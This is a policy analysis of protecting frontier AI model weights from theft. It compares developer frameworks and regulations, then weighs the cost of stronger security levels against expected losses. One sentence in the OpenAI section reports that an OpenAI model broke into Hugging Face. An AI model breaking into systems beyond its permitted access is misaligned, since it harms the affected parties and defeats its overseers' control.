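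The tolerance also has to cover all kinds of attackers combined. If criminal gangs make ten attempts a year, succeed in 1% of them and cause a catastrophe after 0.5% of their thefts, they account for half of the tolerance (10 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.05%). The acceptable chance of success for the 1.4 state campaigns then falls from 1.4% to 0.7%.

### What developers commit to

Anthropic comes closest to describing a risk tolerance, but gives no figure. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 version, in force since July, ties security to what a model can do. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for developers of models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that can automate AI research. For models that only help people with basic training make known weapons, it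 asks for precautions against "opportunistic theft".

The SL4 recommendation is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers, and that if the careful ones pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument is relevant if a state attacks whichever developer is easiest to rob, but any other developer can also use it to justify not improving its own security. For models that help with new weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard. For models that automate research, it promises ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if its competitors have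 stronger safety measures than it does.

Under this policy, Anthropic would base its security requirement on the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so an agreement that included China could lower the required level of security even if China's abilities did not change.

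Anthropic no longer gives fixed lists of controls for future models. It found them "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer has to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. Its earlier plans for ASL-3, which it described as non-binding, list 17 groups of security measures. These include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping for listening devices (Anthropic, 2026).

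In May 2025, Anthropic changed ASL-3 based on judgments about likelihood, without stating any probabilities. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers the standard has to stop. It argued that the danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But if each had Dean's 0.5% chance of being compromised, even 100 such employees would give a 39% chance that at least one is compromised. A state with a spy in place would probably keep the weights to itself, so Anthropic's argument holds for the danger it describes but doesn't cover theft for the state's own use.

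When Anthropic introduced its regular Risk Reports in February 2026, it said that they would "quantify risk", but the ratings are verbal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell whether that is a change from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 5%.

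OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before the company deploys a model with High capability. For models at the next level, Critical, the requirement also applies during development, which matters because a thief can take the weights long before release. The security standard for High models lists types of control, such as layered defences, access management and independent audits, and leaves OpenAI to identify the likely attackers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves the required level of assurance unclear for theft too.

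OpenAI has since begun to replace this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI judged that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet the new laws in California and the EU.

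Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly than either of the other companies. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for most forms of misuse to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The framework gives no probabilities and does not specify which controls each level requires.

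### What regulators ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists security controls and requires each company that signs to define a security goal naming the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, along with any others the company expects, given what its models can do.

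An appendix lists measures, including encryption of the weights, a register of every device that holds them, background checks and independent security reviews. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The chapter also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one can be freely downloaded, which makes sense because stealing the weaker model would add little risk.

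Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of the risks they pose, but they may do so in words, such as by rating a catastrophe "unlikely". The chapter lets each company define the level of risk it accepts.

American states have passed laws that are less specific about security. California's law makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further by requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (2026), sees a need for layered controls beyond ordinary software security. A developer cannot tell from the legal duty alone whether to prepare for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and the costs of the two defences differ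 enormously.

### RAND's 262 controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, has the most detailed requirements for a single security level. It proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organised cybercriminals and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, and designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

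The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND calls highly feasible. RAND does not explain in its summary how it chose them. In the 2024 scores for OC3, 29 of the 38 vectors score above 1, the level above which the 2024 rule called for a specific protection. Only 19 meet a stricter cut-off of a 40% chance of success. Neither count matches the 31, so RAND must have changed the list or the scores, or used another criterion.

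The choice matters because attackers look for routes that a defender has left out. Suppose RAND still uses the 38 attack vectors from 2024, which would leave seven with no control aimed at them. If each of those seven works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries all seven has about a 30% chance of getting through at least one. Some of the 262 controls would probably help against those vectors, which would lower the figure.

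An auditor can check a list of controls, but the list doesn't translate into a probability of theft. If each control worked 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 262 would be working only 7% of the time, so an auditor would nearly always find a fault. Whether the fault mattered would depend on which control had failed and what else relied on it.

Security requirements also need enforcement. RAND separately studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, and identified four elements that an enforcement regime needs, including leadership.

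*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first standard for the top level of the scale, at which data centres should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Neither this standard nor RAND's SL3 proposal covers SL4, the level that Anthropic recommends.

| Document | Probability of theft or harm | Attacker to withstand | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
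| Anthropic, 2026 policy | None | Strongest plausible attackers outside a safety regime, roughly SL4 (advice to the industry) | Examples |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | None | Left to the company's own analysis | Types of control |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | None | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | Not fixed |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | None | The company names them, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders | Listed, with substitutes allowed |
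| RAND, 2026 SL3 proposal | None | Organised criminals and insiders | 262 listed |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | None | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Requirements for data centres |

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

The Financial Times article that placed both companies at or just below SL3 appeared on 4 December 2026. It relied on two anonymous sources and on security assessments that are not public. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. According to Gupta, Anthropic says that it has invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needs cooperation between companies and governments. The rating concerns how well the defences would hold and doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a model, according to newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of the article.

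Anonymous sources and unpublished assessments are weak evidence for an exact level. But they are consistent with the account of Rosen, who spoke under her own name and is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and with Anthropic's August risk report. One reason for a rating below SL3 may be that ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, while RAND's SL3 covers insiders.

SL3 would not satisfy the regulator in the example. Even if an SL3 defence stopped 90% of a state's routine operations, 1.4 campaigns a year would lead to 0.14 expected thefts and a 0.7% chance of catastrophic misuse, seven times the tolerance. The defence would meet the tolerance only if states attempted a theft no more than once every five years.

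The developers can hardly count on that. Two days before the article appeared, the US National Security Agency had warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. Models that can help break codes are an obvious target for intelligence services. If the number of attempts and the chance of catastrophic misuse after a theft both doubled, the acceptable chance of success per attempt would fall from 1.4% to 0.36%.

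Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Those assessments could include the number of state operations aimed at each developer, which outsiders don't know.

### Numerical goals in reactor safety

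Nuclear regulators have for decades used a numerical tolerance alongside fixed rules. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident and no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying of cancer. Because engineers can't observe such small changes, they use a simpler benchmark of severe damage to the reactor core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

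The fixed rules apply regardless of the calculated risk. One of them, the single-failure criterion, requires that a safety system still work when any one of its components fails. An operator can't drop a backup pump just because its model predicts a low enough risk. Regulators use the risk estimates to judge whether the rules are strict enough and whether to allow a change to a plant.

Even for reactors, the operating record is not enough to show that meltdowns happen less than once per 10,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world has accumulated about 20,000, and the best-known meltdowns in that time involved five power reactors, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, though a single tsunami caused three of the five. Engineers instead estimate the rate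 from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

The Commission also left sabotage out of its 1986 goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. For attacks, it uses a "design basis threat", which describes the numbers, weapons, skills and inside help of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. It keeps the details secret and stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. Reactor regulation therefore supports setting numerical goals for accidents and specifying an attacker's capabilities for deliberate attacks, such as the theft of weights.

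### Probability targets against named attackers

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for numerical tolerances in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered limits on risk more principled than the limits on model capability that developers use, because risk limits directly define how much risk is too much. In their view, regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. A numerical target also accounts for changes that a requirement based on a named attacker leaves out. If a developer makes its model less useful for weapons, or if attempts become more frequent, the required defence changes by a calculable amount.

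A developer can meet the target by changing its guesses, without improving its defences. In the example, halving the chance of misuse to 2.5% and the number of attempts to 0.7 a year raises the acceptable chance of success from 1.4% to 5.7%. A 95% defence then passes, and no outsider could prove either new guess wrong. Koessler and her co-authors accept that risk estimates are unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

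RAND, Anthropic, and Thiergart and colleagues all start from the attacker instead, and the EU Code requires companies to do the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do so for algorithmic secrets. An engineer can design a defence against a team of ten professionals with $1 million, and a company can hire such a team to test it, without either knowing how many such teams exist or what they would do with the weights.

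But a requirement that names an attacker still implies a risk tolerance without stating it. A defence that "can likely thwart" an attack might stop 80% of attempts or 98.6%, which at 1.4 attempts a year would mean 0.28 or 0.02 expected thefts a year. Such a requirement also leaves out how often attacks come. A developer that faces one OC4 campaign a year and one that faces twenty would have the same requirement, although the second would expect twenty times as many thefts.

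The two approaches can work together if a requirement states both the attacker and the failure rate. A regulator could ask a developer to stop 98.6% of OC4 campaigns, and could publish the assumptions behind that figure, which are 1.4 campaigns a year and a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse. The regulator would have to set those assumptions itself, ideally with classified intelligence, because a developer benefits from low estimates. If intelligence agencies then saw ten campaigns a year, the requirement would rise to 99.8%. The developer would have to defend only the estimate of its own defences. It knows those best, but still could not test them to that precision at a reasonable price.

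## Choosing between two security levels without a precise probability

A developer with no official tolerance to meet can still compare the price of better security with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the invented developer from the FAIR analysis meets SL3 and could reach SL4 for an illustrative $300 million more a year.

### The reduction that pays for the upgrade

If a theft costs L and the upgrade cuts the yearly chance of theft by d, the upgrade pays when

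d × L > $300 million, or d > $300 million / L.

| Loss from one theft | Cut in the yearly chance of theft that pays for SL4 |
|---|---|
| $210 million, the developer's own average loss | 143 percentage points, which is impossible |
| $1 billion | 30 points |
| $10 billion | 3 points |
| $100 billion | 0.3 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.03 points |

The analyst only has to judge whether SL4 would cut the yearly chance of theft by more or less than the figure in the right-hand column. The FAIR inputs were 1.42 state campaigns a year, each with a 13.7% chance of success, which gave a yearly chance of theft of about 18%. If SL4 lowered the success rate to 5%, the figure in Dean's definition of a well-matched defence, the yearly chance would fall by 11 percentage points to 7%. If SL3 already held the success rate to 5.7%, SL4 would cut the yearly chance by only 1 point.

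If SL4 reduces the probability of theft by 1 to 11 percentage points, it is worth its extra cost when a theft would cost more than $30 billion and not worth it when a theft would cost less than $2.7 billion. A better estimate of the reduction could change the choice only for losses between those two amounts.

### Evidence on the size of the loss

Nobody has measured the harm from a stolen leading model. A thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in development costs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, but the harm to everyone else can be far above or below that. RAND warns that leaked algorithmic insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. If the loss were $3 billion, the higher security level would have to cut the probability of theft by 10 percentage points to break even. That is near the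 top of the plausible range, and better protection for weights would do little to stop leaks of ideas.

The most detailed evidence on harm to the public concerns biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

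The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put the yearly risk there at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers kept their weights closed and blocked jailbreaks and major economies made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. A theft could undo the first two protections but not the screening, so it could add at most the 0.85-point difference to the risk in that world.

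Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the deaths in a similar scenario and their monetary value. His model multiplies six factors, from the number of people with the relevant training to the deaths in an epidemic. He assumed that AI makes another 10% of science and engineering graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. US officials value preventing one death at $8.75 million, so the added harm is worth about $100 billion a year. Median estimates from six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work imply an increase of about 6,000 deaths a year.

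These figures describe AI that anyone can use without safeguards, and a spy agency would probably keep its copy to itself. Suppose that 5% of thefts end with the weights in public circulation, and that comparable models would be free to download two years later anyway. The expected loss from one theft is then

$100 billion × 2 × 5% = $10 billion.

This is a rough basis for the $10 billion row. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with such AI is 1,200 to 305,000, and the same arithmetic gives a loss of about $1 billion to $270 billion, without subtracting the deaths expected anyway. The cut that pays for SL4 could therefore be anywhere from about 30 percentage points down to 0.1. The loss is much more uncertain than the cut SL4 would achieve.

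### What a better estimate is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after some news arrives instead of before it. Suppose that a theft costs $10 billion, and that SL4 is equally likely to cut the yearly chance by 1 point or by 11. A 1-point cut saves $100 million a year and leaves the buyer $200 million worse off. An 11-point cut saves $1.1 billion and leaves the buyer $800 million better off. Buying without further evidence is worth

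0.5 × $800 million − 0.5 × $200 million = $300 million a year.

Someone who knew the true cut would buy SL4 only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × $800 million = $400 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $100 million a year. It would be worth nothing if a theft cost $1 trillion, because even the 1-point cut would save $10 billion and the buyer would choose SL4 either way. It would also be worth nothing if a theft cost $1 billion, because SL4 would lose money in both cases.

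Imperfect evidence is worth less than perfect evidence, and often worth nothing. In the $10 billion example, a test that identifies the true case nine times in ten is worth $50 million a year. A test that is right eight times in ten or less is worth nothing, because SL4 would still look like a reasonable purchase even after a result against it. Five staged attacks at the full OC4 budget would cost $50 million. The chance that at least one succeeds is 52% if the SL3 defence lets in 13.7% of attacks, and 25% if it lets in 5.7%. A buyer who took any success as a sign of the weaker defence would be right only about 63% of the time. An engineer's check of which controls share a login system, or a classified count of state campaigns, would probably be better value.

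Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, measured how much new evidence changed forecasters' estimates. The nonprofit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Of those with both the internet and language models from mid-2025, 5.2% finished all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. After learning the result, 26 of 65 respondents lowered their estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

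That fall would change only the decisions of someone whose threshold for acting lies between 0.2% and 0.3%. But before the trial, nobody knew the result would be so reassuring. When the respondents imagined a repeat in which half the participants succeeded, their median estimate rose to 1.3%. A trial's value depends on all the results it might produce, so a disappointing or unsurprising result doesn't prove that it was a waste of money.

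### When the worst outcomes dominate

Losses from theft may have a fat tail, meaning that the chance of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. If 10% of thefts cost $10 billion, 1% cost $100 billion and 0.1% cost $1 trillion, each group adds $1 billion to the average. Another 0.01% at $10 trillion would add the same amount, so the average depends on where the analyst stops. If a loss ten times larger were only five times less likely, each step would add twice as much as the one before.

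Epidemics seem to behave somewhat like this. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (2009), starts from the fact that past records provide little information about events far outside them. An analyst therefore has to consider many possible scales of damage, and averaging over them produces a fat tail even if the losses at each scale have a thin one. Weitzman also assumes that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer, without limit. The expected harm can then be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

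To get a finite answer, he puts a very large but limited value on the survival of civilisation. In one example, the benefit people get from consuming an amount c is −1/c. Normal consumption is 1, which gives −1, and a catastrophe that ends life gives about −1,000. With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the expected benefit is about

0.995 × (−1) + 0.005 × (−1,000) ≈ −6.

Certain consumption of one-sixth gives the same −6, so people would give up five-sixths, or 83%, of everything they consume to remove the risk.

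Weitzman was writing about climate change, which he found more worrying than the other possible catastrophes he listed, including biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". Applied to weight theft, his argument suggests that the average loss is so large that the precise chance of theft hardly matters. If the average loss is $1 trillion, SL4 pays for itself by cutting the chance of theft by 0.03 percentage points, and even the pessimistic estimate of a 1-point cut is more than 30 times that.

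A very small extra chance of an extreme event can have the same effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Those figures aren't specific to theft, but if a theft added a one-in-a-million chance of such an event, the expected toll would be about 820 lives, valued at $7 billion. If it added a one-in-10,000 chance, the expected loss would be $700 billion, and no expert survey can distinguish between the two probabilities.

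Critics object mainly to the claim that the harm has no limit. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail isn't enough by itself. In his simplified version, α measures how strongly people dislike risk, and k measures how fast probability vanishes as consumption approaches zero, so a low k means a fatter tail. The expected harm is finite when

2 + k > α.

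It is finite for k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, and infinite for k = 1 and α = 3.5. Nordhaus also points out that if harm were unlimited, the world would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact, even at odds of one in 10²⁰. Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) argues that it makes little sense to treat the harm from losing one more dollar as unlimited. If that harm is limited, the infinite result disappears, and a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one.

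Weitzman (2011) answered that he cared more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics. The critics' examples don't refute his more practical point that analysts shouldn't treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero. But if survival has a finite value, probabilities matter a great deal again. In his example, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to one in a million reduces what people would pay from 83% of consumption to 0.1%.

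Nordhaus's other objection, which bears most directly on security spending, is that a terrible outcome should affect a decision only to the extent that the decision changes its probability. Suppose that after nine in ten of the thefts SL4 prevents, the state steals an equally good model from another developer. SL4 must then reduce the probability of theft by ten times as much to justify its cost. For a $1 trillion loss, the required reduction is 0.3 percentage points, which is still well within reach, but for a $10 billion loss it is 30 points, which rules SL4 out. How easily a thief can switch targets may therefore matter more to the choice than the exact chance of a breach.

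### Ranking needs probabilities

An argument that justifies SL4 without probabilities also justifies much more spending. If a theft would cost $1 trillion, SL5 at $3 billion a year breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of theft by 0.3 percentage points, and a $30 billion programme breaks even at 3 points. The size of the loss alone never gives a reason to stop spending, but neither a developer nor a government can afford to prevent every catastrophe.

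Money spent on SL4 is also money not spent on other protections against the same catastrophe. Suppose that a theft would add 0.1 points to the yearly chance of a major epidemic. If SL4 cuts the chance of theft by 6 points, the average of the two cases above, it lowers the chance of an epidemic by

6% × 0.1% = 0.006 points.

If spending $300 million on screening DNA orders lowered the probability of the epidemic by 0.06 points, screening would be ten times as effective. The number of deaths doesn't affect this ranking, because both measures prevent the same epidemic. The tail argument therefore can't help choose between them, but even crude probability estimates can.

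Ranking the two levels doesn't require precise figures either. The order would change only if the estimates were wrong by a combined factor of ten or more. Ranking them therefore takes much less precision than determining whether the yearly chance of theft is 7% or 18%, though a factor of ten is a small error for some of these inputs.

### Choices that hold up across a range

Robust decision methods, such as the one Brown and Cox recommend for counterterrorism, can also compare options by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best option's result in the same circumstances. The analyst finds the largest regret for each option, then picks the option with the smallest maximum.

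Suppose the developer has a cheaper option, which is to spend $60 million a year on separate logins for its alarm and similar repairs. Together these would achieve 60% of the reduction that SL4 would bring. The table shows the regret in millions of dollars a year.

| Loss from one theft | Cut from SL4 | Stay at SL3 | Separate logins | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 point | 0 | 54 | 290 |
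| $1 billion | 11 points | 6 | 0 | 196 |
| $10 billion | 1 point | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| $10 billion | 11 points | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| $100 billion | 1 point | 700 | 160 | 0 |
| $100 billion | 11 points | 10,700 | 4,160 | 0 |

If the analyst thinks losses above $10 billion are implausible, separate logins have the lowest maximum regret, at $200 million, compared with $290 million for SL4 and $800 million for staying at SL3. If losses of $100 billion are plausible, SL4 has by far the lowest maximum regret, because its regret can never exceed its $300 million price, while the regret from not buying it grows with the loss.

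The method doesn't assign a probability to each row, but the choice of rows has nearly the same effect. An analyst who adds a row with a $1 trillion loss determines the result, even if that loss is a million times less likely than the others. The robust choice can then favour any expensive protection, a problem that ranking by probability avoids.

Adding probabilities to the same figures makes it clearer that the disagreement is about the average loss from a theft. If cuts of 1 and 11 points are equally likely, SL4 prevents 2.4 points more theft than separate logins do, for an extra $240 million. It is the better purchase only if the average loss exceeds $10 billion. That average could come from one theft in a hundred causing $1 trillion of harm while the rest cause none. The developer and its critics can argue about the average loss and still agree to install separate logins in the meantime,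 since those do well unless a theft costs very little.

A developer that waits for better evidence risks theft in the meantime. Weitzman describes a similar dilemma for climate policy, where both the accumulated gases and the investments to avoid them may be hard to reverse. Weight theft is harder to reverse than some of the spending to prevent it, because nobody can recall a copied file but a developer can stop paying for guards and monitoring. Some costs of SL4, such as a redesigned data centre, would be sunk. But if most of the $300 million is running costs, the developer can adopt SL4 now and cancel it if later evidence is reassuring.

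### Slower research, and harm that others bear

The $300 million leaves out what may be the largest cost. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage argues that security is expensive mainly because it slows research and products. Fewer people can work directly with the weights, and researchers who can't discuss their work catch fewer of one another's mistakes. He thinks a company could not accept a measure that slowed it by 50%, or one that drove its researchers to a competitor.

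The FAIR analysis valued a month of the developer's lead at $50 million. If SL4 slowed research by 10%, the developer would lose 1.2 months a year, worth $60 million, and the cut in theft probability needed to justify SL4 at a $10 billion loss would rise from 3 percentage points to 3.6. A 50% slowdown would raise it to 6 points. These changes are modest for a regulator worried about epidemics, but they matter more to a government that mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead. At 0.19 thefts a year, with a 60% chance that a rival uses the copy and gains six months, the developer loses on average about 0.7 months of lead a year to theft. Security that slows research by more than about 6% would therefore lose more lead than it saved, even if it prevented every theft.

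Brundage nevertheless favours strong protection for weights, because few people need direct access to the file. He doubts that protecting most algorithmic secrets is worth the cost. He also wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing secure hardware and software. If half of the $300 million went to design work and five developers split that half equally, each would pay $180 million in total. The cut in theft probability needed to justify the spending, at a $10 billion loss, would then fall to 1.8 percentage points.

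Sharing costs doesn't solve the problem that the developer bears little of the harm. If SL4 cuts the yearly chance of theft by 11 percentage points, it saves the developer about $23 million a year in expected losses, but it saves everyone together $1.1 billion a year if a theft costs $10 billion. A developer that counts only its own losses would refuse SL4 even if the upgrade stopped one certain theft every year, because that theft would cost it $210 million, less than the upgrade. Better estimates of the yearly chance are therefore worth nothing to it for this decision, although they could be worth $100 million a year to a regulator.

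Brundage notes that a hacked company may face no consequences if the public never finds out. Making developers legally liable for the harm would help only in part, because some thefts would stay hidden. If a developer had to pay the full $10 billion but only 30% of thefts became public, it would expect to pay $3 billion per theft, and an 11-point cut in the annual probability of theft would save it $330 million a year, just enough to justify SL4. If only 20% became public, the saving would be $220 million and the developer would stay at SL3. A subsidy would work even if no theft were discovered, but it would have to cover about $277 million of the $300 million.
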